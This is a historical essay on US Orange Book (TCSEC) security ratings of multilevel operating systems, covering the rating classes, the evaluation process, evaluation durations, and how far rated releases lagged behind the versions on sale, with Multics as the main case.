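# Evaluation Time and Version Lag in Orange Book Ratings of Multilevel Operating Systems

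## What an Orange Book rating covered and how a product earned one

The Orange Book, named for the colour of its cover, is the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (TCSEC), a US Department of Defense standard for judging how well a computer system protects classified and other sensitive information. The Department issued it in August 1983 and reissued it with some revisions in December 1985. Until the late 1990s, the National Computer Security Center (NCSC), part of the National Security Agency (NSA), used it to rate commercial products, mainly operating systems, under the Trusted Product Evaluation Program (TPEP). Products that passed went on the Evaluated Products List (EPL), where government buyers could look up the class each had reached. A rating held only for the release the evaluators had examined, and vendors kept changing their software during the evaluation. A release could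 therefore earn its rating after the vendor had moved on to the next one, a gap known as version lag and measured in releases or months.

The demand for such systems came from the military. Agencies had handled classified data by running batches of jobs on machines in locked vaults, but by the late 1960s they were moving to computers that many people used at once from terminals. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes two Air Force cases. The Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews, and by 1970 it wanted to process those missions on mainframes that people without clearances also used. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data. Both needed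 a multilevel system, one that holds data of several classifications and serves users with different clearances at the same time. A task force under Willis Ware reported in 1970 that existing technology could not provide a secure system open to uncleared users. Two years later, a panel led by James Anderson and Ted Glaser proposed research on a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to information, protects itself, and is small enough to analyze completely. At first the government paid contractors to build such systems. In the late 1970s, the Department of Defense decided instead to publish criteria, let computer makers build the systems, and evaluate the results.

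### The classes

The criteria sort systems into four divisions, D, C, B and A in rising order, and into seven classes, D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Each class from C1 upwards adds to the requirements of the class below. Class D holds products that were evaluated but failed to qualify for a higher class. In division C, access control is discretionary, which means the owner of a file decides who may read it. C1 requires a credible separation between users who are assumed to cooperate, and vendors seldom aimed for it. C2 requires logins and an audit record that make each user individually accountable. It also requires the system to clear memory and disk space before reassigning it to another user, a feature called object reuse.

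At B1 the system must enforce rules that no owner can waive. This is mandatory access control, and it works on labels. Every subject (a running process, for instance) and every storage object (a file, a device, a segment of memory) carries a label consisting of a classification level and a set of categories such as NUCLEAR or CRYPTO. Let a subject's label be (s, S) and an object's (o, O), with the small letter for the level and the capital for the set of categories. The Department of Defense (1985) then lays down two conditions:

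- The subject may read the object only if s ≥ o and S ⊇ O.
- The subject may write to the object only if s ≤ o and S ⊆ O.

B1's condition on writing allows a Secret process to write into a Top Secret file but not into an unclassified one. This is meant to stop Trojan horses, which are programs that do something useful and secretly do something else as well. A Trojan horse running at Top Secret can read Top Secret files, but it can't write what it has read into a file with a lower classification. B1 also requires labels to stay with data that leaves the machine, including markings at the top and bottom of each printed page, and it requires a model of the security policy, which may be informal. Lipner recalls that NCSC staff called the class "mandatory access control training wheels". They expected vendors to start there and then build for the higher classes. B1 was also about as far as an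 existing operating system was likely to get if its security had been added afterwards.

B2 is a much bigger step, because most of its new requirements concern how the trusted computing base (TCB) is built. The TCB is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. At B2 it must consist of largely independent modules, with the protection-critical parts separate from the rest and each module holding only the privileges it needs. The vendor must supply a formal model of the policy, a proof that the model is consistent with its axioms, and a descriptive top-level specification, which describes the TCB's interface by its effects, exceptions and error messages. B2 also extends labels and mandatory rules to every resource that a program outside the TCB can access, directly or indirectly. It requires a trusted path for logging in that no program can counterfeit,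 and separate functions for operators and administrators.

B2 also requires the vendor to search for covert storage channels and to measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. A covert channel leaks information against the mandatory rules without anyone opening a forbidden file. For example, a user with a Secret clearance who cannot read a Top Secret file may still be able to discover whether it exists, which reveals one bit. A program that can create and delete such files can send any number of bits this way. B2 requires configuration management as well, meaning control over every change to the source code, specifications, tests and documentation. This includes tools that compare a new version of the TCB with the previous one and confirm that only the intended changes were made. A vendor with a B2 rating therefore already had the means to show exactly how two releases differed.

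B3 mainly requires a small TCB. The TCB must meet the three conditions of the reference monitor, and the Department of Defense asks for "significant system engineering" to remove any module that is not critical to protection. The design must rest on one complete and conceptually simple protection mechanism. The covert channel search extends beyond storage channels to all covert channels, including timing channels. For any file, it must be possible to list people and groups who may not have access. The system must monitor security events as they accumulate, alert a security administrator once they pass a threshold, and stop them if they continue. It must also recover from a crash without losing its protection. It must be highly resistant to penetration, rather than relatively resistant as at B2. A1, the highest rating, adds no features to B3. Its extra assurance comes from formal specification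 and verification of the design.

A product's rating was the highest class at which it met every requirement, so a single gap could lower the rating by a class. A 1982 draft of the criteria named RACF, IBM's security add-on for its MVS mainframe system, as a candidate for C2, but RACF was rated C1 in 1984. The surviving documents do not explain why, but Lipner remembers that discussion centred on the object reuse requirement, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the machine too much. Features beyond the class earned little more than a note in the results. The August 1999 version of the *TCSEC Criteria Concepts FAQ* warns that a B1 system with a B2 trusted path gives significantly less confidence in that path than a B2 system would.

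### One release on one hardware base

A rating applied to a specific software release running on a specific hardware base. If the vendor revised either, even in a minor way that did not affect security, the revised product had no rating until the National Computer Security Center (NCSC) had dealt with the new version. The NCSC's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures*, last updated in November 1998, state without qualification that a new version does not inherit the rating and that "it is not an evaluated product".

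The rule was strict because a fault anywhere in the TCB can defeat the security policy, so any change to TCB code must be analysed before anyone can call it harmless. In a B1 system with retrofitted security, the TCB may include much of the operating system, and the analysis was manual. The NCSC later let trained vendor staff do much of that work under the Rating Maintenance Phase (RAMP).

A rating covered an exact combination of release, hardware and settings, called the evaluated configuration. The Final Evaluation Report listed its hardware and software. Some evaluations depended on particular optional features being on or off, and in the Trusted Facility Manual the vendor explained to administrators how to set up the machine to match. A site could therefore leave the evaluated configuration without installing a new release, by turning on the wrong option or running the software on an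 unlisted model.

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) observed that none of the computers the NCSC had rated included network interface software in the evaluated product, although many of them would end up on networks. Adding that software would put security-critical code that no evaluator had seen into a system that customers had bought for its rating, and for some of the machines it would formally void the evaluation. The NCSC had published a network interpretation of the criteria, known as the Red Book, in 1987, but it was already under revision, and the report considered the part on whole networks to have little direct application to real ones. The report concluded that criteria have to accommodate changes in technology if products in the field are to "remain true to their evaluations". A computer could run exactly the release on the EPL and still fall outside what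 the evaluators had examined, because ordinary use needed a component that the evaluation had left out.

### Four phases to a rating

In the early 1990s, a product went through four phases before it was listed on the EPL. The NCSC designed these phases to run alongside the vendor's own development.

For the preliminary technical review, two or three evaluators visited the vendor for briefings, read what the vendor could show them, and wrote a report of 20 to 40 pages on the hardware's protection features, the outline of the software, the subjects and objects, and the product schedule. They judged whether the high-level design could reach the class the vendor wanted. On that basis, the NCSC accepted the product, rejected it, or suggested changes. The review was best done during product planning or early in development.

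The next phase, vendor assistance, ideally lasted throughout design and implementation. A team of three to five evaluators could comment on how a design decision might affect the rating and explain what an Orange Book requirement meant for the product. If a question about a requirement was likely to recur, the NCSC could turn the answer into an official interpretation so that later teams would rule the same way. The evaluators also did an initial review of the vendor's guide to the security features, the Trusted Facility Manual, the design documentation and the test plan. It is unclear how much assistance vendors actually got. NCSC officials told the National Research Council's committee that they consciously tried not to "advise" vendors, partly for legal reasons, and the committee describes the phase as mostly monitoring and comment. The phase usually ended six to eight months before the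 product's release.

For design analysis the team grew to between five and eight, depending on the target class and the complexity of the product. After the vendor had formally trained them in the system's internals, the evaluators worked through all the documentation and wrote the Initial Product Assessment Report. This report, typically 100 to 200 pages, described the system and argued, requirement by requirement, that it met the class. It then went to the Technical Review Board (TRB), a panel of senior computer security experts whose main job was to keep evaluations consistent. Board members read the report and sent comments, and the team briefed them on the points they had raised. The board and the team then recommended that the NCSC accept the product for formal evaluation, accept it once the vendor had met certain conditions, or call another board meeting on unresolved issues. The ideal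 time to start was when the vendor had frozen the design, finished the implementation and begun testing.

Formal evaluation began with a public announcement, the Product Bulletin, which named the product and its target class. The National Computer Security Center's guide for vendors, *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988), requires the design to be final and marketable by this point and allows no further development on the release under evaluation. The team settled the open questions from the design analysis and drew up a test plan, which consisted mostly of the vendor's own tests, with others added by the evaluators. The TRB met again to review the plan, though for some products the NCSC combined this meeting with the earlier one. After testing, the vendor fixed any security-relevant anomalies and the affected tests were rerun. The team presented the results to the TRB, and the NCSC awarded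 the rating on the recommendation of both. It then published an EPL entry and the Final Evaluation Report, which was essentially the earlier report with the test results added.

According to the National Research Council, vendors usually began shipping to ordinary customers during formal evaluation, so the first buyers of a release normally ran it unrated, even when everything went to plan. In mid-1992 the NCSC had eleven products in vendor assistance, twelve in design analysis and seven in formal evaluation, while sixteen were on the EPL.

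A product aiming for B2 or above went through the same phases, with more work in each. During vendor assistance, the vendor also had to produce a configuration management document, a system architecture document, a covert channel analysis, the formal model and the top-level specifications. In formal evaluation, the team reviewed the code to see whether the TCB's structure met the architecture requirements, to check it against the top-level specification, and to find ideas for attacks. Penetration scenarios then went into the test plan alongside the functional tests. The Orange Book also required testers to analyse source code at B1, but did not require it to match a top-level specification. Testing was more exhaustive from B2 upwards, where vendors had to test every interface to the TCB. For C1 to B1, the National Computer Security Center told vendors in 1988 that it was probably enough to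 test each security mechanism, such as audit or access control, since the looser structure of those systems would most likely make anything more impractical. At A1, the evaluators also checked the proofs.

### The readiness review

By November 1998 the NSA had reorganized these steps around the vendor's readiness. The procedures of that date divided the process into pre-evaluation, evaluation and rating maintenance, and much of what had been vendor assistance then came before the evaluation itself.

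A vendor first submitted a proposal, which the NSA judged on the product's market as well as its technical merit. In the technical assessment that followed, a small team briefly reviewed the state of the product and its evidence and recommended what help the vendor needed. The NSA would lend advisers, typically two, to vendors whose products were high priority or used new technology. Vendors seeking a C2 or B1 rating usually had to hire their own.

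Before evaluation, a product had to pass an Intensive Preliminary Technical Review, in which about five evaluators spent seven to ten days with the vendor's developers. The sample timetable for C2 and B1 products allots roughly three days to presentations on the hardware, the software, the access rules and the change procedures, four to reading documents and two to writing the report. The team had to finish the report before it left the site. The vendor had to have all the evidence that the Orange Book requires ready for the review, except the code for individual test cases. The team could recommend evaluation, evaluation after minor repairs, more guidance from the NSA, advice from someone else, or an end to the effort. A vendor that was still not ready after a second review had to start again with a new proposal.

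After a successful review, the vendor and NSA signed an Evaluation Agreement with a schedule, and the configuration was frozen from that date. The National Computer Security Center lists changes to the approved configuration and any 30-day delay by the vendor among the grounds for termination. The rest of the process resembled the older scheme. The team trained for two to three weeks, analysed the design, wrote the assessment report, presented it to the TRB, tested the product at the vendor's site and returned to the board with the results. For products at B1 and below, the board considered the design and test plans in one meeting, while higher classes still had two.

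Under the procedures, an evaluation was expected to begin about eight months before the product's release if the NSA could assemble a team at once. If it could not, the product waited. Because of this rearrangement, evaluation times under the old and new schemes are not comparable. A count from the Evaluation Agreement leaves out the proposal, the advice, the readiness review and possibly a queue, whereas a count from the start of vendor assistance under the older scheme includes a good part of the product's development. A figure for evaluation time therefore means little without its starting event.

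### A rated product and an approved system

An EPL entry did not give anyone permission to process classified data. The Department of Defense distinguished two kinds of evaluation. The NCSC evaluated products without regard to where they would be used. A certification evaluation was a technical assessment of whether a particular system was secure enough for a particular mission. After certification, a designated approving authority decided whether to accredit the system, which meant formally accepting it for use in a stated environment.

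Certifiers had to consider factors that product evaluators did not, such as locks, procedures, staff clearances and stray electronic emissions. The National Research Council nevertheless found certification more subjective and less rigorous than product evaluation, with standards that varied from agency to agency. It also complained that users had begun to apply the ratings to whole installations, where they meant little. For example, users would say that a system of many computers from different vendors, linked by various networks, needed to be B1.

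The NCSC's report on a product was used as evidence in certification, but the approving authority remained responsible for the decision. When a vendor released a new version, the authority had a rating and a long report only for the old one, and had to judge how much of that evidence still applied.

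## How long evaluations took, and why

In February 1998, staff of the Trusted Product Evaluation Program expected a successful evaluation at C2 or B1 to take about a year, according to their *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1998). They counted from the day a product passed its readiness review to the final technical review, excluding the vendor's preparation, which they said varied considerably. The figure was a forecast, and they gave no average of past cases to support it. Evaluations took longer for classes above B1, for complex systems, when problems arose, and when the vendor changed the configuration it meant to sell.

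Vendors had reason to measure evaluation time from an earlier point, the proposal or even the decision to build a trusted product. The choice of starting point made a bigger difference under the older scheme. According to the National Security Agency's *Information Systems Security Products and Services Catalogue* (1992), the vendor did most of the work during vendor assistance and so controlled the pace. Once a product entered design analysis, it had to be on sale within twelve months. The catalogue listed the products in both phases but gave no dates for them. Only formal evaluation had a published starting date, in the Product Bulletin, so most of the surviving durations are measured from that date.

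Starting dates are hard to recover because an EPL entry gave the date of the rating but not the date the evaluation began, and it superseded the bulletin that gave the starting date. The January 1992 catalogue still included one superseded bulletin, from September 1988, which announced that the NCSC would begin formal evaluation of a secure local area network from Boeing, a candidate for A1, that October and finish in 1991. The NCSC had finished by 5 December 1991. If it kept to the schedule, formal evaluation alone took between 27 and 38 months, as the NCSC had expected.

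The official dates conflict for OS/32, a C2 candidate from Concurrent Computer. The bulletin gives March 1991 as the start of formal evaluation, but the list of changes for December shows that the product had moved out of design analysis since the previous quarterly edition.

### The dated cases

Few B-class evaluations have both a recorded start date and a recorded finish date. The best documented is that of Multics, a time-sharing system that began at MIT and that Honeywell sold commercially. Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* takes its dates from the government's final report and includes recollections from people on both sides of the evaluation. For SEVMS, a security-enhanced version of Digital Equipment's VMS operating system, the bounds on the evaluation dates come from the 1992 catalogue and Smith's *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, a survey of evaluations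 completed between 1984 and 1999.

| System | Class | Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multics MR11.0 | B2 | Evaluation begins, December 1982 | Rated 1 September 1985 | About 33 months | Official dates |
| XTS-200 | B3 candidate | Formal evaluation begins, July 1990 | Unfinished on 5 December 1991 | Over 16 months | Official dates |
| UNIX System V Release 4.1 Enhanced Security | B2 candidate | Formal evaluation due to begin, March 1991 | Due to finish December 1992 | 21 months planned | Official schedule |
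| SEVMS | C or B candidate | Already in design analysis, 5 December 1991 | First rating in 1994 at the earliest | At least two years | Inferred from a listing and a later survey |
| Trusted Xenix 1.1 | B2 | IBM develops it, mid-1980s | Report numbered 1991 | Roughly five years, including development | Later history and a report number |
| System V/MLS 1.1.2 | B1 | No date in the list of completed evaluations | Report numbered 1989 | Unknown | Official but incomplete |
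| Digital's VAX security kernel | No rating | No start date on record here | Cancelled 1990 | Unknown | Later history |

The Multics figure has a different starting point from those in the 1990s bulletins, because in 1982 the NCSC had not yet divided its work into the phases it used later. Olin Sibert, a Multics specialist who joined the evaluation team after the start, believes the early months went mostly on administration, such as arranging training and getting a first set of documents. Ten years later that work would have come before formal evaluation. The final report came out on 1 June 1986, nine months after the rating, so anyone who needed the full analysis to certify an installation had waited about three and a half years from the start. As late as 1998, the programme's staff conceded that reports sometimes appeared long after the evaluation.

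In December 1991, three products were in formal evaluation, and two of them were late. The NCSC had scheduled those two, OS/32 and the XTS-200, to finish in the third quarter. The XTS-200 was a minicomputer from Honeywell Federal Systems whose operating system, STOP, had a security kernel. The third product, AT&T's B2 version of UNIX, had another year to go.

Smith counts three completed evaluations of SEVMS between 1994 and 1996, each of a different version. The SEVMS figure of at least two years assumes that the earliest of these was the evaluation already in design analysis in December 1991. It doesn't include the time spent before then.

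The five-year interval for Trusted Xenix is a misleading measure of evaluation time because it includes development and a change of owner. Lipner relates that IBM built this B2 version of the Xenix operating system for the PC, then gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a security consultancy, instead of continuing to market it. The end date is also uncertain, because the year in a report's number could differ from the year of the rating. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first A1 system, received its rating on 24 December 1984, but its report has a 1985 number.

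### Evaluations that ended without a rating

In 1990 Digital cancelled the evaluation of a high-security system for its VAX computers. Lipner, who later co-wrote a paper on the project's lessons, calls it the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor and blames an insufficient market. The evaluation produced no rating, so it is not in any count of completed evaluations, however long it had run.

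That omission biases the averages downward. The EPL listed only products that completed evaluation, and a slow evaluation gave the vendor more time to run out of money, patience or customers and withdraw. Statisticians call an unfinished evaluation censored, because we know only that it would have taken longer than it had already run. The 16 months for the XTS-200 is a censored figure. A vendor deciding in 1990 whether to enter the programme would have been wrong to plan on the average for completed evaluations.

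Withdrawals also occurred in the lower classes. Between the previous edition of the EPL and that of 5 December 1991, a proprietary operating system from Microsoft left the programme. In the same period, the NCSC completed no new evaluations of systems or subsystems, extended one existing rating, and moved one product into formal evaluation.

Multics might have ended the same way. Sibert thinks only the cancellation of the product could have prevented a B2 rating, and Honeywell's successor Bull did cancel it in June 1986, nine months after the rating. He recalls that the evaluators made many compromises to finish in time and relied on promises of future work, especially on tests and documentation. Because of the cancellation, nobody did that work, so the 33 months understate how long it would have taken to meet every requirement in full.

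### About five ratings a year

Lipner counts 76 Orange Book evaluations from 1984 to 1998: one at C1, 32 at C2, 28 at B1, six at B2, five at B3 and four at A1. The B classes account for 39, or fewer than three a year. That figure overstates the number of multilevel operating systems, because the count includes some databases and network components, as well as successive versions of the same product.

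| Years | Ratings in all classes | Of which B1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1988 | 13 | 0 |
| 1989–1993 | 22 | 12 |
| 1994–1995 | 28 | 12 |
| 1996–1998 | 13 | 4 |

Smith finds much the same rate in the official lists, perhaps five Orange Book evaluations in a typical year, with a brief jump in 1994 and 1995. Lipner's total also averages five a year, but the average falls to 3.7 without those two years.

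These rates of output do not directly measure how long anyone waited, but they allow a rough check. In mid-1992, nineteen products were in design analysis or formal evaluation. The NCSC issued six ratings in 1992 and five in 1993, and at that pace it would have needed about three and a half years to clear the nineteen. It then issued seventeen in 1994, enough to clear them in about two years. These estimates are only a guide, since some products dropped out and some ratings went to new versions of products already on the list. Both are well above the year that the staff quoted in 1998, but they also start from an earlier point.

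A small number of rated products can result from a lack of candidates as well as from slow evaluation. Lipner attributes the shortage of products at B2 and above largely to weak demand from government and other customers. That explanation is less convincing for C2 and B1, where vendors had already committed to evaluation and were waiting in a queue.

### Too few evaluators

In the 1992 catalogue, the NSA described the NCSC as "hard-pressed to keep pace with the release cycle" of evaluated products and wrote that the resources to re-evaluate every new version were not available. Smith reasons that limits on staff and other resources would explain the small number of ratings, since the NCSC at first performed every evaluation itself.

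Sibert recalls that nobody on the Multics evaluation team worked on it full time. The evaluators did penetration testing in bursts, with long intervals in between when they worked on other products or tasks. He estimates that the search for flaws took one to two person-years of work, spread over perhaps six months. In 1998 a product that had passed its readiness review could still wait for a free team, and the one-year forecast, taken literally, includes that wait.

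The programme charged vendors nothing, so a vendor in a hurry could not pay for a bigger team. Some evaluators came from federally funded research organisations, and other governments lent people for some products.

Evaluators had to know the product, so adding more people would not have been enough. Honeywell had first hired Sibert to teach its advanced Multics courses, and the evaluation team was in his class. Deborah Downs, who led the evaluation, decided afterwards that the team needed a Multics expert, and he began consulting for the NSA. Early on, he explained to the team where Honeywell developed the system, which he remembers as a turning point. Until then the team had dealt only with the company's federal division, which he says had nothing to do with development.

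Vendors were short of people too. Earl Boebert, who managed special Multics projects at Honeywell, recalls that the company's Phoenix division hated the B2 effort because it saw Multics as a threat to its planned mainframe system. Phoenix charged his office so much for the developers' time that he hired his own team. Conflict within a vendor could therefore delay an evaluation, though Van Vleck records no schedule that would show how much time this rivalry added.

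### Disputes over the wording

Many of the people who wrote the Orange Book had worked on computer security since the 1970s and shared a vocabulary, but teams of other people had to apply it. Lipner notes that the 1982 public draft named real or planned systems as examples of each class, and that later drafts dropped these examples. The evaluators therefore had to decide what a requirement meant without an example for comparison.

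The requirement for discretionary access control, which started in division C and carried over into B1, applied to "named objects" such as files and programs. It was unclear whether these included the channels that running programs use to pass messages to one another. If they did, a vendor might have to add access checks and auditing to a part of the system that had never had them. People also argued over whether a C2 or B1 system could contain any objects outside access control and auditing, and if so which. They disagreed too about how far logins and audit records should apply to computer operators, who already had physical access to the disks and printouts in the machine room.

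Much of the argument took place on Dockmaster, a Multics machine that the NCSC ran for evaluators, vendors and consultants. People posted more than 2,500 entries to its open forum on the criteria between 1985 and 2000. An entry from March 1988 defines "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security." Lipner quotes it to show the evaluators' perspective, though it could also have been a joke at their expense. Most entries were technical, but he finds an adversarial tone in some from the mid and late 1980s, as vendors realised the process would be harder than they had expected.

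Marvin Schaefer, one of the center's senior staff, remembers a fight over whether the object reuse requirement meant that the system had to erase a page of memory when a program gave it up, or could wait until just before handing it to the next program. He recalls that interpretations "took forever" and that management always ended up settling them by decree.

Schaefer accepts part of the blame on the authors' behalf. They left some ambiguities in deliberately, to give designers room, and failed to notice others. They wrote as technologists, without a contract lawyer's care for wording. The companies that commented on the drafts did not catch the problem because they read into the text whatever meaning made sense to them. Even a C1 evaluation was difficult to get through.

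Schaefer is less forgiving about what he calls the evaluators' revolt. He thinks they went out of their way to find fault with Multics and, by extension, with Roger Schell, the center's deputy director, who had long promoted it. He says he intervened at senior staff meetings over the evaluators' prolonged failure to reach a consensus. Sibert, who was on the team, says senior staff had a rosy picture of Multics based on what they remembered from a decade earlier. The basic mechanisms worked, he says, but the product included much more than those. He also says that the Orange Book's writers "should have written it differently" if they had meant something else, since the evaluators had to apply it as worded.

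Both men were recalling events from many years earlier, and each had taken a side in the disagreement. They agree that senior staff and evaluators expected different things of the same system, and that the evaluators kept finding deficiencies the senior staff had not foreseen. Neither says how many months the disagreement added to evaluations.

A former vendor employee told Lipner about a later case. The product was a distributed system whose TCB was a dedicated microcomputer running only evaluated software. It met the access control requirement in an unusual way, and the evaluators made the vendor build a tool that reported access rights in a form they could follow. They also insisted on an isolated TCB for a computer used only for administration, although no untrusted user or program could reach it. The employee complained that evaluators "made up" an interpretation whenever a system did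 not work as they thought a product should.

The NCSC eventually created a formal procedure for interpretations. According to the Trusted Product Evaluation Program, experienced evaluators drafted each ruling, posted it on Dockmaster for vendors to comment on, and sometimes revised it several times before it became official. Vendors told Lipner's source that they found the process opaque and one-sided. The vendor whose product had raised the question might have to wait through the rounds of comment.

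### Design documents beyond the text

At C2 and B1, the Orange Book required a user's guide to the security features, a manual for administrators, test documentation and a modest amount of design documentation. The design documentation explained the approach to protection and the interfaces between the TCB's modules. At B1, it also explained how the system satisfied its policy model.

By the mid-1980s, according to Lipner, evaluators wanted much fuller design documents even for these classes. They argued that they could not otherwise understand a system well enough to judge it. Vendors often had incomplete or outdated design documents, and they thought extensive documentation was excessive for a product of moderate security. The evaluators prevailed, and vendors hired staff or contractors to write design documents for them, which the vendors' own developers did not use.

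Both positions are reasonable. Evaluators new to an operating system need documents to learn its design, unless they read the code or ask its developers to spend time explaining it. But vendors had to write these documents after the product existed, when the documents could no longer guide its design, and they could not have predicted from the Orange Book how much work this would take. The programme later published guidance on the form and content of design and test documents and used it in deciding whether to accept a product, so vendors at least knew what to prepare before evaluators arrived.

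At B2 the Orange Book itself required more, and some delays came from documents that really were missing. David Bell, co-author of the policy model that Multics was supposed to implement, was working at the NSA during the evaluation. The head of product evaluation asked him to look at the documents, and he reported that nothing in them connected the Multics design to the model. He volunteered to write the connection, and went through the functions one at a time, noting which rule or sequence of rules in the model each one carried out. The Multics designers replied that some of the functions on his list were not visible at the boundary of the TCB and that he had missed others that were. After a couple more exchanges, both sides agreed. The repair was fairly simple, but it depended on an author of the model being available.

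### Old systems and missing pieces

Lipner observes that disagreements over the criteria were especially common when a vendor tried to bring an existing product up to C2 or B1. These older products had objects and behaviors that nobody had designed with labels in mind. When Control Data's NOS earned C2 in May 1986, the evaluators noted that it already had some mandatory controls but could reach B1 only after several changes to its existing mechanisms.

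Multics was designed with security in mind from the beginning, but it too was hampered by its age. The system dated from the 1960s, and Honeywell added mandatory access control in the 1970s. In 1974 its most privileged layer had about 44,000 lines of code, and its trusted processes had another 10,000. Much of this code had nothing to do with security, and the designers had put it there for efficiency. Van Vleck writes that this mixture made the security code infeasible to verify. A project to move the unrelated code out ended in 1976 when its funding collapsed.

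Retrofitting cannot be the whole explanation, because the XTS-200 missed its deadline despite having a security kernel from the start. Its software line went back to SCOMP, which the NCSC had already examined at A1. The NCSC allowed the XTS-200 12 to 15 months of formal evaluation, compared with 21 for AT&T's enhanced UNIX at the lower class of B2, which fits the idea that a purpose-built system is quicker to evaluate.

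Multics also entered evaluation without features and practices that the Orange Book plainly required, and Sibert considered these gaps the serious problems. The system did not audit successful accesses and had weak control over administrators' roles. Honeywell also lacked adequate design documents, software configuration management, and functional tests of the security features. The company did not welcome the news, since Multics had been successful without these things. Honeywell's marketing head in Phoenix at the time remembers being struck by how much work it took just to record events for auditing.

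Honeywell's evaluation started in December 1982, and the Orange Book did not come out until August 1983, so the company could not have prepared for the final text. Later vendors could, but the older scheme still allowed them to finish a product during the evaluation. The Trusted Product Evaluation Program explained in 1998 that evaluations used to take longer partly because they included time for developers to sort out their documentation and testing. Some of the time recorded for earlier evaluations was therefore spent on preparation, which the NCSC later moved to before the official start.

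### The labour of analysis

Even a finished product with good documents took a lot of work to evaluate. The penetration testing of Multics ran from February to July 1984. The team brainstormed possible flaws, then checked them against the code and, where necessary, on a running machine. According to the final report, the evaluators proposed 106 hypotheses, explored 84 and confirmed 70 as flaws, three-quarters of which nobody could exploit. Sibert remembers five critical flaws and a dozen or so minor ones, so he may be leaving out the harmless cases. None was a design fault, and most were simple programming errors.

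Sibert had been confident that the team would find nothing serious. On the evening after the first brainstorming session, he wrote a program that hid a fake directory entry in the 168 characters available for the pathname of a link. With it he could create an entry point into the most privileged layer of the system, and he demonstrated it to the team the next day. He still thinks the confidence in the architecture was justified, but the implementation had accumulated errors that only a search would uncover. The evaluators then read printed listings of the core of the system page by page, looking for places where the system checked a value and then used it later, after a hostile program might have changed it.

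Functional testing followed in the summer of 1985. Honeywell ran its large test suite and the evaluators added their own tests, which together found about 72 more flaws. Honeywell released fixes for the critical ones before the rating. Penetration and functional testing took perhaps nine of the 33 months. The rest went to training, documents, missing features, arguments and waiting, but no surviving account breaks down that time.

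The National Research Council called the NCSC's evaluation of implementations "very time consuming" and pointed out that it delays the arrival of evaluated products on the market, because evaluators can examine an implementation only once it exists. Extra staff would not have removed this delay. The council's committee proposed an independent review of the design early on, followed by evaluation in the field based on reports of faults. Products would reach customers sooner, but the earliest buyers would not have the full benefit of evaluated security, and the most cautious customers would probably wait.

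The cost of evaluations is further evidence of the labour involved. Smith reports an unnamed vendor's informal estimate, from the mid-1990s, that a just-finished B1 evaluation had cost $2.5 million. Vendors paid for travel, for training the evaluation team and for the time developers spent answering questions, but would not have paid a government fee. Some also had to pay for improvements to the product. The estimate is one company's figure for one product, and it is unclear whether it includes such improvements.

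In 1992, defenders of the evaluation process replied that developing a trusted product took at least ten times as much time and resources as evaluating it, so any real savings in cost and schedule would have to come from faster development. This ratio is plausible for effort but hard to accept for elapsed time, because a 33-month evaluation would then imply more than 27 years of development. The argument also does not address the vendors' main complaint. A company has to develop its product anyway, and waiting another year or two for a rating after the product is finished hurts sales no matter how long development took.

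### Attempts to shorten the wait

The NCSC tried to make the analysis itself more efficient. It gave evaluators outlines for their reports, templates for typesetting them and a questionnaire of about 200 questions on a product's design and security. Vendors had to cover the same questions early in the process. These aids reduced the amount of writing and the chance of a late surprise, but evaluators still had to do the reading themselves.

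The readiness review was meant to catch unfinished products and missing documents. From then on the programme did not announce a product as being in evaluation until it had passed the review, and its staff could reasonably promise a shorter evaluation because the worst candidates never started one. The programme expected the evaluation to take a year but published no matching figure for preparation, so its forecast does not show whether vendors got from proposal to rating any sooner. The staff warned that even after the review a product might go through several releases, drop out or fail.

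The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology planned to relieve the shortage of government evaluators by handing evaluations at B1 and below to commercial laboratories. Under the Trust Technology Assessment Program, vendors would pay an accredited laboratory, which could hire more staff as demand grew. In February 1998 the Trusted Product Evaluation Program still had many details to settle.

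Europe had already moved evaluations to laboratories under its own criteria, the ITSEC. Smith found that ITSEC evaluations outnumbered Orange Book ones in almost every year of the 1990s, and he credits the laboratories with part of the growth in ITSEC evaluations. The ITSEC also let vendors tailor the list of security functions to products they already had, and an evaluation roughly comparable to an Orange Book one cost about $1 million. The British government also enforced its rule on buying evaluated products. Any of these could have attracted vendors even if evaluations were no faster. Laboratories came to the United States too late for a fair test under the Orange Book, which produced only three ratings in 1998.

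## How far rated releases fell behind the releases on sale

A slow evaluation leaves a rating out of date only if the vendor ships a newer release in the meantime. Version lag is the gap between the release on the EPL and the release its vendor is shipping on the same day. The lag in releases is the number of successors that have gone on sale, and the lag in months is the time between the shipping dates of the rated release and the newest one.

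Many B-class systems complicate the comparison because they were security-enhanced versions of standard products. AT&T's System V/MLS ran together with UNIX System V, and SecureWare's CMW+ was a multilevel version of Apple's A/UX. Such a system could be the newest release in its own line and still depend on an old release of the standard product.

Version lag is also only one of the things people might mean by calling a rated system obsolete. There are at least four:

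- The vendor has replaced the release with a newer one. Version lag measures only this.
- The rating covers only hardware that is no longer on sale.
- The release lacks a fix for a known security flaw.
- The vendor has discontinued the product.

A system can be obsolete in one of these senses and current in the others. A discontinued product has no successor, so its version lag stops growing however old it gets. A vendor may keep fixing a release for years after replacing it. A release with no version lag can still lack a fix for a recently discovered flaw. Under the Orange Book, installing the fix took the machine outside its rating.

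### A measure of version lag

Let T be the time from a release's shipping date to its rating, and r the interval between releases. On the day it is listed, the rated release is T/r releases behind, rounded down. If T is 24 months and the vendor ships a release every six months, the rated release is four behind, counting the one that goes on sale that day. Unless someone extends the rating, the lag then grows by one release every six months and reaches six after a year on the EPL.

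Suppose a new release ships every r months, and extending the rating to it takes M months from the day it ships. If M is less than r, the current release is unrated for its first M months and rated for the remaining r − M, which is a share 1 − M/r of the time. With M at two months and r at six, the current release is rated two-thirds of the time. If M is at least r, the next release is out by the time the rating arrives, so the current release is never a rated one.

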